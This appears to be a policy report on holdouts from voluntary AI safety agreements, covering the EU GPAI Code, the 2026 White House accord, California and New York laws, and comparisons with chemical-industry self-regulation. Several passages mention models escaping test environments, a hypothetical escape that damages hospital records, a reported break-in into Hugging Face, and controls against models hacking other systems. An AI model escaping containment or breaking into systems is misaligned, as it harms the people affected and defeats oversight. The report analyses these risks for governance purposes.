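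Sales figures alone would not show whether customers penalise non-signatories, because the main non-signatories differ from the signatories in many other ways. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which a company can download and run on its own computers, often at a much lower price, and this attracts some buyers whether or not the developer has signed. Other differences restrict use in Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released three months before the Code, withheld the rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the EU. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. If Meta or DeepSeek sells little in Europe, its refusal to sign is only one possible reason, and these restrictions came first.

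A fair test would follow the same developer before and after its decision, in Europe and somewhere the Code matters less. Suppose Norwick's share of business customers falls from 10% to 8% in Europe in the year after it refuses to sign, and from 10% to 8.5% in Canada. Because the share also fell by 1.5 percentage points in Canada, most of the European fall probably has another cause, perhaps a rival's better model. Only the remaining half a percentage point could plausibly be the effect of refusing, and only if nothing else changed in Europe alone.

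Public authorities have less freedom than central banks had with their currency dealers. Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, the criteria for awarding a contract must relate to what the authority is buying, and cannot concern a supplier's general corporate policy. A hospital can ask Norwick for test results on the model it wants to buy. If the hospital insisted that Norwick sign the code and refused to look at the results, Norwick would have a decent case for challenging the decision.

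Insurers have so far focused more on the technology itself than on whether its developer has signed a code. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions depend on whether generative AI was involved in the harm, and make no exception for signatories' models.

Investors' reactions would be very hard to detect even if they existed. Meta's turnover in 2024 was about $165 billion, so a fine at the AI Act's 3% maximum would be roughly $5 billion. When Meta announced its refusal in July 2025, its market value was about $1.8 trillion. If every investor had concluded that day that the maximum fine was certain, the shares should have fallen by less than 0.3%, and they often move more than that on an ordinary day. The same fine would matter far more to a firm of Norwick's size, but a private company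 has no daily share price that would show the effect.

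## How has the United States treated developers outside voluntary AI agreements?

The United States has no federal statute equivalent to the EU's AI Act, and the federal government has dealt with AI developers mainly through voluntary agreements. A developer that stays outside them seems to have lost little so far. But California's safety law already binds large developers regardless of what they have signed, and New York's will do so from January 2027.

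### Meta and the federal model reviews

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines AI models for dangers to national security, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. Developers give it access by agreement. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on pre-release tests, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to provide early access. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

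Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, reported that Meta was then the only major US developer without a formal agreement and that its policy staff were still negotiating with the Commerce Department. The *New York Times* reported on 23 June, citing four people, that the administration was pressing the company to join. The pressure came in emails, whose contents Meta did not publicly confirm. After the story was published, Meta also had to explain why it was refusing something its main competitors had accepted, which may have worried it more than the emails did.

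Developers had no legal duty to comply with the requests. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies, but needs authority from a statute to make a private company hand over a model. Meta was fully a holdout but was not breaking any law, because this order only invited developers to take part.

It is unclear whether Meta ever signed the agreement. A deal seemed close in June, when Hale (2026) published *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Meta did sign a different document with the White House in September, but that document does not commit it to giving the government access to models.

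In early August, the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but it had still not published the text on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). An unpublished framework is almost useless as a compliance benchmark. Norwick could not compare its simulation with tests it had never seen, and a judge could hardly blame Norwick for falling short of them.

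### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a document of fewer than 400 words. News reports call it both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It followed the unauthorised-access incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had disclosed.

The accord contained four commitments and no dates. The companies agreed on the first deadlines with a White House task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

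| Commitment in the accord | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
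| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The commitment to an external auditor is weaker than it looks, because each company decides what its controls are meant to do. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text, says the auditor must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a developer's control is to check one conversation in every million for signs of hacking, and it does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". An outside auditor ought to be a better judge than a competitor, but would still be judging the controls against aims the companies set.

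The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices. Those standards and practices could be much more useful than the accord for judging a developer's conduct, if the companies publish them and make them specific.

### What happens to a signatory that breaks the accord?

The document sets no penalty for non-compliance. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. In AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He also thought that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while calls for regulation were growing, though this point is more political than legal.

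A signatory could still face legal action over its public statements. If a company announced that an independent auditor was checking its controls when it had not hired one, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat the announcement as deceptive, as it did when Google allegedly misstated its compliance with an advertising code. The FTC would find it much harder to challenge a missed deadline that the company openly admitted. The president may not favor such cases either. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump named agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC.

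### The companies that did not sign

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear whether either company refused a request to sign. More than 30 people sat at the table, and most of them did not sign.

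Mark Zuckerberg came up with the American accord and circulated the first draft, which his company, Meta, had written. Meta had refused the EU's code, and three months before the draft the administration had been pressing it to accept model reviews. As the table shows, a company's position on one agreement revealed little about its position on the others.

| Developer | EU GPAI Code | Federal model reviews, June 2026 | September accord |
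|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All chapters | Taking part | Signed |
| Google | All chapters | Taking part | Signed |
| OpenAI | All chapters | Taking part | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Taking part | Signed |
| Microsoft | All chapters | Taking part | Not signed |
| Meta | None | Negotiating | Signed |

Microsoft stayed out of the accord but joined the other two. A court that treated a missing signature as a sign of carelessness would therefore judge the company differently depending on the text, without learning anything about its models. The three texts also contain different commitments. A company might accept government tests but object to promising a board committee, or prefer a short American pledge to a long European code. The administration does not appear to have punished Microsoft or Amazon, and the December deadlines do not apply to them.

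### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law does not cover developers whose models all stay below the computing threshold, however capable those models are.

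A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the developer identifies capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and who inside the company ensures that these practices are followed. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

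SB 53 brings in outside standards through one item on this list, which requires the developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute does not name the GPAI Code or any other text, or require a developer to adopt a particular standard. If Norwick were large enough to fall under the law, it could write that it had studied the Code's evaluations and preferred its own simulation because the simulation finds more faults. Norwick would have to explain its choice, but the burden would be lighter than in Europe because SB 53 does not provide for an official to decide whether the alternative is adequate.

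The law's stricter requirement is that developers follow the framework they publish. Suppose Norwick writes that it will run the simulation for two weeks before every release, then cuts one run to three days because a competitor is about to launch. Although it signed no voluntary agreement, Norwick would be in breach of its own framework, and California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million even if the model turned out to be harmless.

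This duty could give the September accord legal force it lacks by itself. If OpenAI wrote into its California framework that an external auditor would examine its controls every year, skipping the audit would break SB 53. Microsoft has not promised the White House an auditor, but California requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors, and a developer that used none would have to say so publicly. The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

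Federal guidance may also gain legal effect through California's requirement that developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated text, and does, then counts as complying with California's reporting duty. The September accord would be a poor candidate because it has no rules on reporting incidents.

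### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in early 2026. The Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so no developer can be in breach of them as of December 2026.

The bill New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have made reasonableness a direct legal test, and lawyers would have looked to codes to define it. The amended Act drops the ban and closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they approach outside standards and industry best practice. New York's Act is stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents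 in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

Neither state exempts signatories of the GPAI Code or the accord. A developer that has signed the Code can save considerable work by reusing much of its European paperwork, but a non-signatory with a good framework of its own already has the same material.

### Defences for following the federal framework in Texas and Colorado

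NIST, the federal agency that houses CAISI, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. It added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. Some state legislators have tied legal advantages to following the framework, much as Ohio did with data-security frameworks.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It prohibits, for example, developing an AI system with the intention of encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through means such as complaints from others, adversarial testing or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework.

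Suppose a rogue team at Norwick builds a version of the model designed to talk users into committing fraud. If testers discover this during the simulation, Norwick can use the defence even if it never consulted the NIST framework. If an internal auditor finds it while reading old project files, Norwick must show that it substantially complied with a recognised framework. A developer that ignores the framework therefore lacks only one route to the defence and is otherwise no worse off. Texas presumes that every defendant took reasonable care, whether or not it followed NIST, until the attorney general shows otherwise. Because the Act mostly targets deliberate misconduct, few careful developers should need the defence.

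Colorado's 2024 law would have given the framework more weight. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Companies using these systems also had to run a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. A company that had found and fixed a violation could defend itself only if it also followed one of these frameworks. Without one, even a company that fixed the violation promptly would have had no such defence, and it might also have broken the separate duty to run a programme.

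That law never took effect. Colorado delayed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. The new law is mainly about telling people when automated systems help make decisions about them, and it drops the risk-management programme and the defence tied to it.

### Has Congress overridden the state laws?

Congress has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but it has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself cancel any of them, since that takes a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

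Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September 2026, according to Duball, and no override appears to have passed since. Trump opposed federal legislation on AI safety, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier congressional report. SB 53 therefore remains in force, though a new statute or a successful lawsuit could change that quickly.

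### How the accord could come to define reasonable conduct

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress did so, Microsoft and Amazon would have to hire auditors like other developers.

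Negligence law could make the accord a benchmark for non-signatories without Congress, but a claimant would need evidence that developers follow it, and there is little of that yet. Stan's list of deadlines shows companies still forming teams and choosing auditors, and nobody has said when the first audit must be complete.

Suppose that by 2028 all six signatories have had two audits, and the auditors found and closed several routes models could take from a test environment to the open internet. Norwick, which has no auditor, then releases a model that escapes through one of those routes and damages a hospital's records. The hospital would have a strong argument that a careful developer would have hired an auditor. If the audits had instead consisted of interviews and a review of company policies, Norwick could reply that an auditor would have missed the fault too, and the accord would be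 weak evidence that it was careless.

California's attorney general might also cite the accord as evidence of "industry-consensus best practices" under SB 53. But six companies, without Microsoft and Amazon, are fairly weak evidence of a consensus, and the statute would require Norwick only to describe its approach to such practices.

A court may consider some of these issues sooner in a class action filed against OpenAI in San Francisco after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claim relies on California's computer-crime law, according to Duball's summary of a *Wired* report. The accord is unlikely to help the claimants much, because OpenAI signed it after the break-in and California's rules of evidence generally prevent claimants from using a defendant's later precautions to prove fault.

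## Do holdouts weaken or strengthen frontier AI safety frameworks?

The laws in California and New York let developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. A shared code could raise the standard of those frameworks, but a developer that refuses to join may tempt the others to do less. Refusals may also improve a code, because its drafters may otherwise never learn which measures are useless.

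### Why it can pay to stay outside

One developer's safety work benefits its competitors. If Norwick stops its model from shutting down a hospital's network, the industry avoids the public anger and rushed legislation that might have followed. Nash points out, in a discussion of American trade associations' environmental codes, that firms can get many of an association's collective benefits without joining.

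Suppose five developers, including Norwick, are considering a safety code. Each adopter pays 10, and its work gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 4. If all five adopt the code, each receives 20 and pays 10, for a gain of 10. If only Norwick leaves, it still receives 16 from the other four and pays nothing, so its gain rises from 10 to 16. The gain of each remaining adopter falls from 10 to 6.

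| Other developers that adopt | Norwick's gain if it adopts | Norwick's gain if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 0 | −6 | 0 |

Norwick is better off by 6 in every row if it stays outside the code, because an adopter pays 10 and gets back only 4 of the benefit it creates. If all five developers reason this way, nobody adopts the code and nobody gains. Norwick would have an incentive to adopt if staying outside cost it more than 6 extra. That cost could come from lost customers, extra requests for information or the risk of a fine. A fine of 60 would be enough only if Norwick thought it had more than a 10% chance of paying it.

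This code would still benefit its adopters with one or two holdouts, since even three adopters would gain 2 each. With a third holdout, the two remaining adopters would lose 2 each and would be better off with no code.

Competition makes leaving more attractive. If Norwick uses the time it saves to release its model early and takes business worth 1 from each of the other four, its gain from leaving rises from 6 to 10. The others then have a reason to shorten their own tests, even if they never formally leave.

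Drafters may respond to holdouts by weakening the code. Suppose they halve it, so that each adopter pays 5 and gives every developer a benefit of 2. Norwick would then gain only 3 by leaving, so an extra cost of 4 for outsiders would keep all five developers in, though it is too small to protect the full code. But halving the code also reduces what each adopter adds to the group's total gain, from 10 to 5. Five adopters of the half code produce a total of 25, less than the 30 produced by three adopters of the full code. Halving the code is therefore sensible only if the drafters would otherwise lose at least three of the five developers.

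These sums assume that a developer outside the code does no safety work, but Norwick does some. If its simulation costs 10 and benefits everyone by 4, it contributes as much as a signatory that runs the tests, while a signatory that files the right documents but skips the tests contributes nothing. The example also assumes that Norwick receives only a small part of the benefit it creates. If its own customers would pay over 10 more in total for a safe model, it would do the work without any code.

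### How a binding duty changes the sums

A law that binds every developer removes most of the saving from refusing to sign the code. Suppose the law requires work that costs 7 and gives each developer a benefit of 2.8, and the code adds work that costs 3 and gives each a benefit of 1.2. Norwick must do the legally required work whether or not it signs. By refusing the additional work, it saves 3 and loses 1.2, a gain of 1.8. If explaining its own methods to the regulator costs 2 more than reporting under the code, refusal leaves it 0.2 worse off. With the law, the extra cost of staying outside the code only has to exceed 1.8 to make signing the better choice, compared with 6 without it.

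This works only if Norwick expects the regulator to enforce the law. If Norwick thinks nobody will check, it faces almost the same temptation as before. The Commission's enforcement powers therefore probably matter more to the GPAI Code's survival than the number of signatories.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in the American chemical industry. Its trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no targets for reducing pollution, and members assessed their own progress. No outsider had to verify it, and for at least the first decade the association expelled nobody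 for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with non-members, using the emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 firms owned these facilities, and 130 of those firms belonged to the programme in 1990. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and branch of the industry.

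Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards their relative performance improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. They were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster than non-members.

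The industry as a whole cut its emissions faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before, so the acceleration came from non-members. One interpretation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew public attention to the firms that had not joined. A code can apparently put more pressure on non-signatories than on signatories.

In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) separates free riding from adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join a code to hide their record, and moral hazard occurs when members neglect the work after joining. Responsible Care seems to have suffered from both. The platforms that dropped measures from the EU disinformation code while remaining signatories created a similar problem, though they dropped the measures openly.

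Later research both supports and complicates these findings. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) followed plants from 1988 to 2001 and accounted for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside. But in a companion study of industrial accidents, they found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. The results are compatible because an explosion wrecks a firm's own plant, while neighbours suffer much of the harm from pollution, so members have more reason to follow the parts of the code on accidents.

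If AI resembles this case, developers will guard most carefully against failures that would hurt their own company, such as the theft of a model, and less carefully against harm that mainly affects other people.

The American nuclear industry did better. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its own assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. King and Lenox concluded that a code may need penalties from informed outsiders. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes often use third parties to check compliance. By 2002 the chemical association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside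 verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Agreements under the threat of a law

An industry may accept a voluntary agreement because it fears that the legislature will impose something worse. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998) analysed this in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, using a mathematical model of a regulator and a polluter. In the model, the polluter does not know whether the legislature will impose a rule if the two fail to agree.

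If the rule would cost Norwick 100 and Norwick sees a 40% chance that the legislature will pass it, Norwick would accept any agreement costing less than 40. If the chance falls to 10%, that limit falls to 10. Segerson and Miceli found that such agreements could leave the environment better or worse protected, depending on the strength of the threat, the two sides' relative bargaining power and the cost of raising public money; a weak threat and a polluter with strong bargaining power produce a weak agreement.

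Their basic model has no holdouts because a single firm does the bargaining. Na Li Dawson and Segerson (2008) extended it to an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax. They found that some firms would still take part while others benefited for free. The participants would accept this free riding because the tax would cost them more.

The EU has already passed its law, so a developer cannot prevent the Article 55 duties by signing the GPAI Code or escape them by refusing. The American accord of September 2026 is closer to the model, but the threat of legislation is weak while Congress is deadlocked over AI, so signatories have little reason to accept anything expensive.

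### What a holdout can contribute

A holdout can show that another method works, but only if somebody compares it with the Code's tests on the same model. Suppose engineers plant 12 faults in a model. The Code's tests find six of them, and Norwick's simulation finds nine, including five of those six. Norwick's method is better, but using both would find ten faults. The AI Office, which must review the Code at least every two years, could use a result like this to add the simulation without dropping the existing tests. The office would learn nothing if Norwick kept the results secret or tested only its own model against faults it had chosen.

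Refusing can also expose a measure that is too weak or too demanding, if the company gives specific reasons. A drafter can learn very little about what to change from Meta's general complaint that the Code went beyond the AI Act. xAI at least identified a chapter. Norwick's objection to having four separate risk roles in a company of ninety people would be more useful still, because the AI Office could check whether small firms struggle with the measure and amend it if they do.

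Third, holdouts could help clarify the law. If every developer signed, the AI Office could spend years discussing what the Code means without deciding what Article 55 requires. A non-signatory forces it to consider that question. Other firms benefit only if the answer becomes public through guidance, a reasoned decision or a court judgment, not if officials accept Norwick's simulation in a private conversation.

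A holdout with no testing programme and no stated reasons makes none of these contributions.

### Four frameworks compared

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) independently assesses nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The table, which relies mainly on the institute's evidence, compares two full signatories of the GPAI Code with Meta, which refused to sign, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The xAI document dates from August 2025, weeks after the company signed.

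| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Mostly descriptive; two levels for each type of risk | Mostly descriptive; "High" and "Critical" levels | Some numerical test scores for cyberattacks; none disclosed for chemical and biological risks | Numerical scores for two types of risk, with no link to particular safeguards |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly review of whether it followed its procedures; outside review of some risk reports | Outside tests "when warranted" | Outside experts "where appropriate"; no audit | Some material for outside review; no audit |
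| Security | Keeps or improves its existing protections against misuse and theft | Independent security audits for models at the High level | Required measures depend on the model's risk level | Aims to stop theft by motivated non-state actors |
| Incident reporting | Separate policy for EU and Californian rules | No written duty to tell outsiders that a model has passed a risk threshold | Reports critical incidents "as appropriate" | May notify the authorities |

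The two signatories go further than Meta on outside checks. Anthropic promises a yearly third-party review, though it covers procedure rather than whether the models are safe, and OpenAI has outsiders audit its security. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* repeatedly lets the company decide when it needs outside experts.

The companies are harder to rank on thresholds. The Code asks for measurable risk tiers, but most of the thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public frameworks are descriptions, such as whether a model could meaningfully help with a cyberattack. Meta, which has no commitment under the Code, uses test scores to decide which models count as a high cyber risk. Numerical thresholds do not always make a framework better. xAI's framework has them but does not specify which safeguards apply when a model crosses one. The signatories may have given the AI Office more precise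 thresholds in the unredacted frameworks that the Code requires them to submit.

The differences over incidents matter less than they appear to, because the law imposes many of the same requirements. Meta must report serious incidents under the AI Act and Californian law, regardless of what it considers appropriate. But signatories accept tighter deadlines, such as two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

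Meta has continued to develop its framework despite refusing to sign the Code. In April 2026 it published a new version, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "more rigorous". Meta added loss of control as a risk and promised a report with each major release, covering test results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. It also promised the official in charge of risk enough "human, financial, and computational resources", which is very close to the wording of Measure 8.2 of the Code. Meta may have taken the wording from the Code, or both texts may use a stock phrase. Either way, Norwick could adopt the parts of a code it likes without signing.

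### Clauses about what rivals do

Several frameworks let a developer consider its competitors' conduct when deciding what safeguards it needs. Their defenders reasonably argue that if a careless company has already released a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, a careful company may prevent few attacks by holding back a similar one, and may lose honest customers to the careless company.

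OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in light of the risk that other companies' models already create. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, and its safeguards must remain more protective than those of the other companies. Anthropic may justify a release partly by comparing its model's abilities and safeguards with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve.

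One of the tests for the highest risk level in Meta's framework is whether releasing a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. But the level also covers models whose continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, so this argument would not always keep a model out of that level.

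The danger is that each developer compares itself with the worst one. Suppose a reckless release raises the yearly chance of a major attack on a hospital from 2% to 5%. Each of four other developers could add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.5 with relaxed ones. If all four relax, they add 2 points in total instead of 0.4, even though each developer's share looks small beside the 3 points the reckless company added. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase should prevent this if the company applies it strictly, because relaxing safeguards is harmless only when attackers can already do everything they want with the rival's model.

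Some of the index's reviewers thought such clauses encouraged a race to the bottom. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own when a model approaches a dangerous level. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat in particular for undermining frameworks "across the board". In the earlier version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised that if it could not reduce a critical risk, "we will stop development" and take the measures in an accompanying table. The corresponding sentence in the 2026 framework mentions only the table.

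Three of these four companies have signed the whole Code, so holdouts are at most part of the explanation. The clauses also depend on what a rival releases, whether or not it has signed the Code. A well-protected model from Norwick would give OpenAI no reason to relax anything, but a poorly protected model from a signatory might.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. That fairly describes the promises to pause, but the commitments tied to law have held up better. Under the Code, signatories may proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and the summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu lists no exception for a competitor's behaviour. Anthropic's voluntary policy contains the comparison with competitors, but under its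 separate compliance framework, written with EU and Californian rules in mind, the company judges the remaining risk by the scale and probability of harm. A regulator that holds Anthropic to that framework can ignore what its rivals are doing.

The Code has its own comparison, which relaxes some duties, such as publishing summaries, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Its effect differs from that of the clauses about rivals because a developer has to match a safe model to qualify, rather than point to a dangerous one.

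### What the drafters changed

The Code's safety chapter narrowed most clearly in the risks that every signatory must assess. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among its systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks for developers to consider. The final chapter names four risks that signatories must always address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

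The drafters also cut back whistleblower protections. Prović notes that earlier drafts had their own provisions, whereas the final text refers to the existing EU directive, which probably does not protect employees in the United States. The chapter still gives examples of good practice, such as internal reporting channels and a ban on retaliation. California's law fills part of the gap by protecting employees who report catastrophic dangers and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

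The drafters may have made both changes to win signatures, although Meta still did not sign. Developers had a clear interest in a shorter chapter, and the AI Office held separate workshops for them with the drafters. But both changes also have a legal explanation. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the abilities of the most capable models, so discrimination, which much simpler systems can also cause, may fall outside the definition. The Act also applies the whistleblower directive to breaches of its own rules, so the drafters may have thought a second set of provisions unnecessary. Nothing public shows which reason decided the matter.

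The drafters may have weakened the final chapter to attract developers, but they kept requirements that companies would hardly have volunteered. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safety restrictions, unless a similarly safe model is available. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, and must normally let them publish within 30 business days.

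### Does signing explain the differences?

The table roughly compares the index's July 2026 results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Signed the Code? | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, December 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
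| Anthropic | All chapters | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | All chapters | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | All chapters | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | None | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| Mistral | All chapters | Not assessed | 0.33 | Not assessed | F |

Full signatories have the three highest scores, but the lowest also belongs to a full signatory, Mistral, which has no published safety framework. Mistral may have given one to the AI Office privately, since the Code does not always require publication, and the index relies mostly on public documents. Between the index's two editions, the overall scores of the three leading signatories barely moved, while Meta's rose by 0.22 and xAI's fell by 0.52.

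These changes don't show that refusing the Code improved Meta's practices or that signing a chapter harmed xAI's. The institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel changed slightly. For the first time, xAI also didn't return the institute's questionnaire, which left the reviewers with less information. The index slightly favours signatories because signing the Code is one of its 37 indicators.

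Selection is the bigger problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already held the top three places in the institute's July 2025 edition, which appeared before the Commission published its first list of signatories. Signing was also easier for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which already did much of what the Code requires. The OpenAI framework that the reviewers graded in 2026 dated from April 2025, three months before the Code was finished, so signing cannot explain its contents. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company had since explained how its safety work matched the Code.

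Whether a developer has published a safety framework is a poor predictor of whether it has signed the Code. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks. Six of them have signed the whole Code, xAI has signed one chapter, and the other five, including Meta and the chipmaker NVIDIA, have not signed. Of the Code's 21 full signatories, 15 are not on METR's list, though many of them probably have no model powerful enough to need such a framework.

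The law explains some of the recent progress better than the Code does. California's requirement to publish a framework took effect in January 2026, and Meta released its new version in April. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks at five companies, including Meta and xAI, to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU. Anthropic's compliance framework also closely follows the Californian statute in its definition of large-scale harm, which covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

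King and Lenox could examine chemical firms that joined or left Responsible Care during their study. Researchers can't yet do the same for frontier AI, because no large developer is known to have changed its position on the GPAI Code since August 2025. If Meta signed a revised Code in 2027, researchers could compare how its testing changed with how testing changed at developers whose status stayed the same. They would need records of the tests Meta ran, because a company can quickly rewrite its framework without changing its testing.
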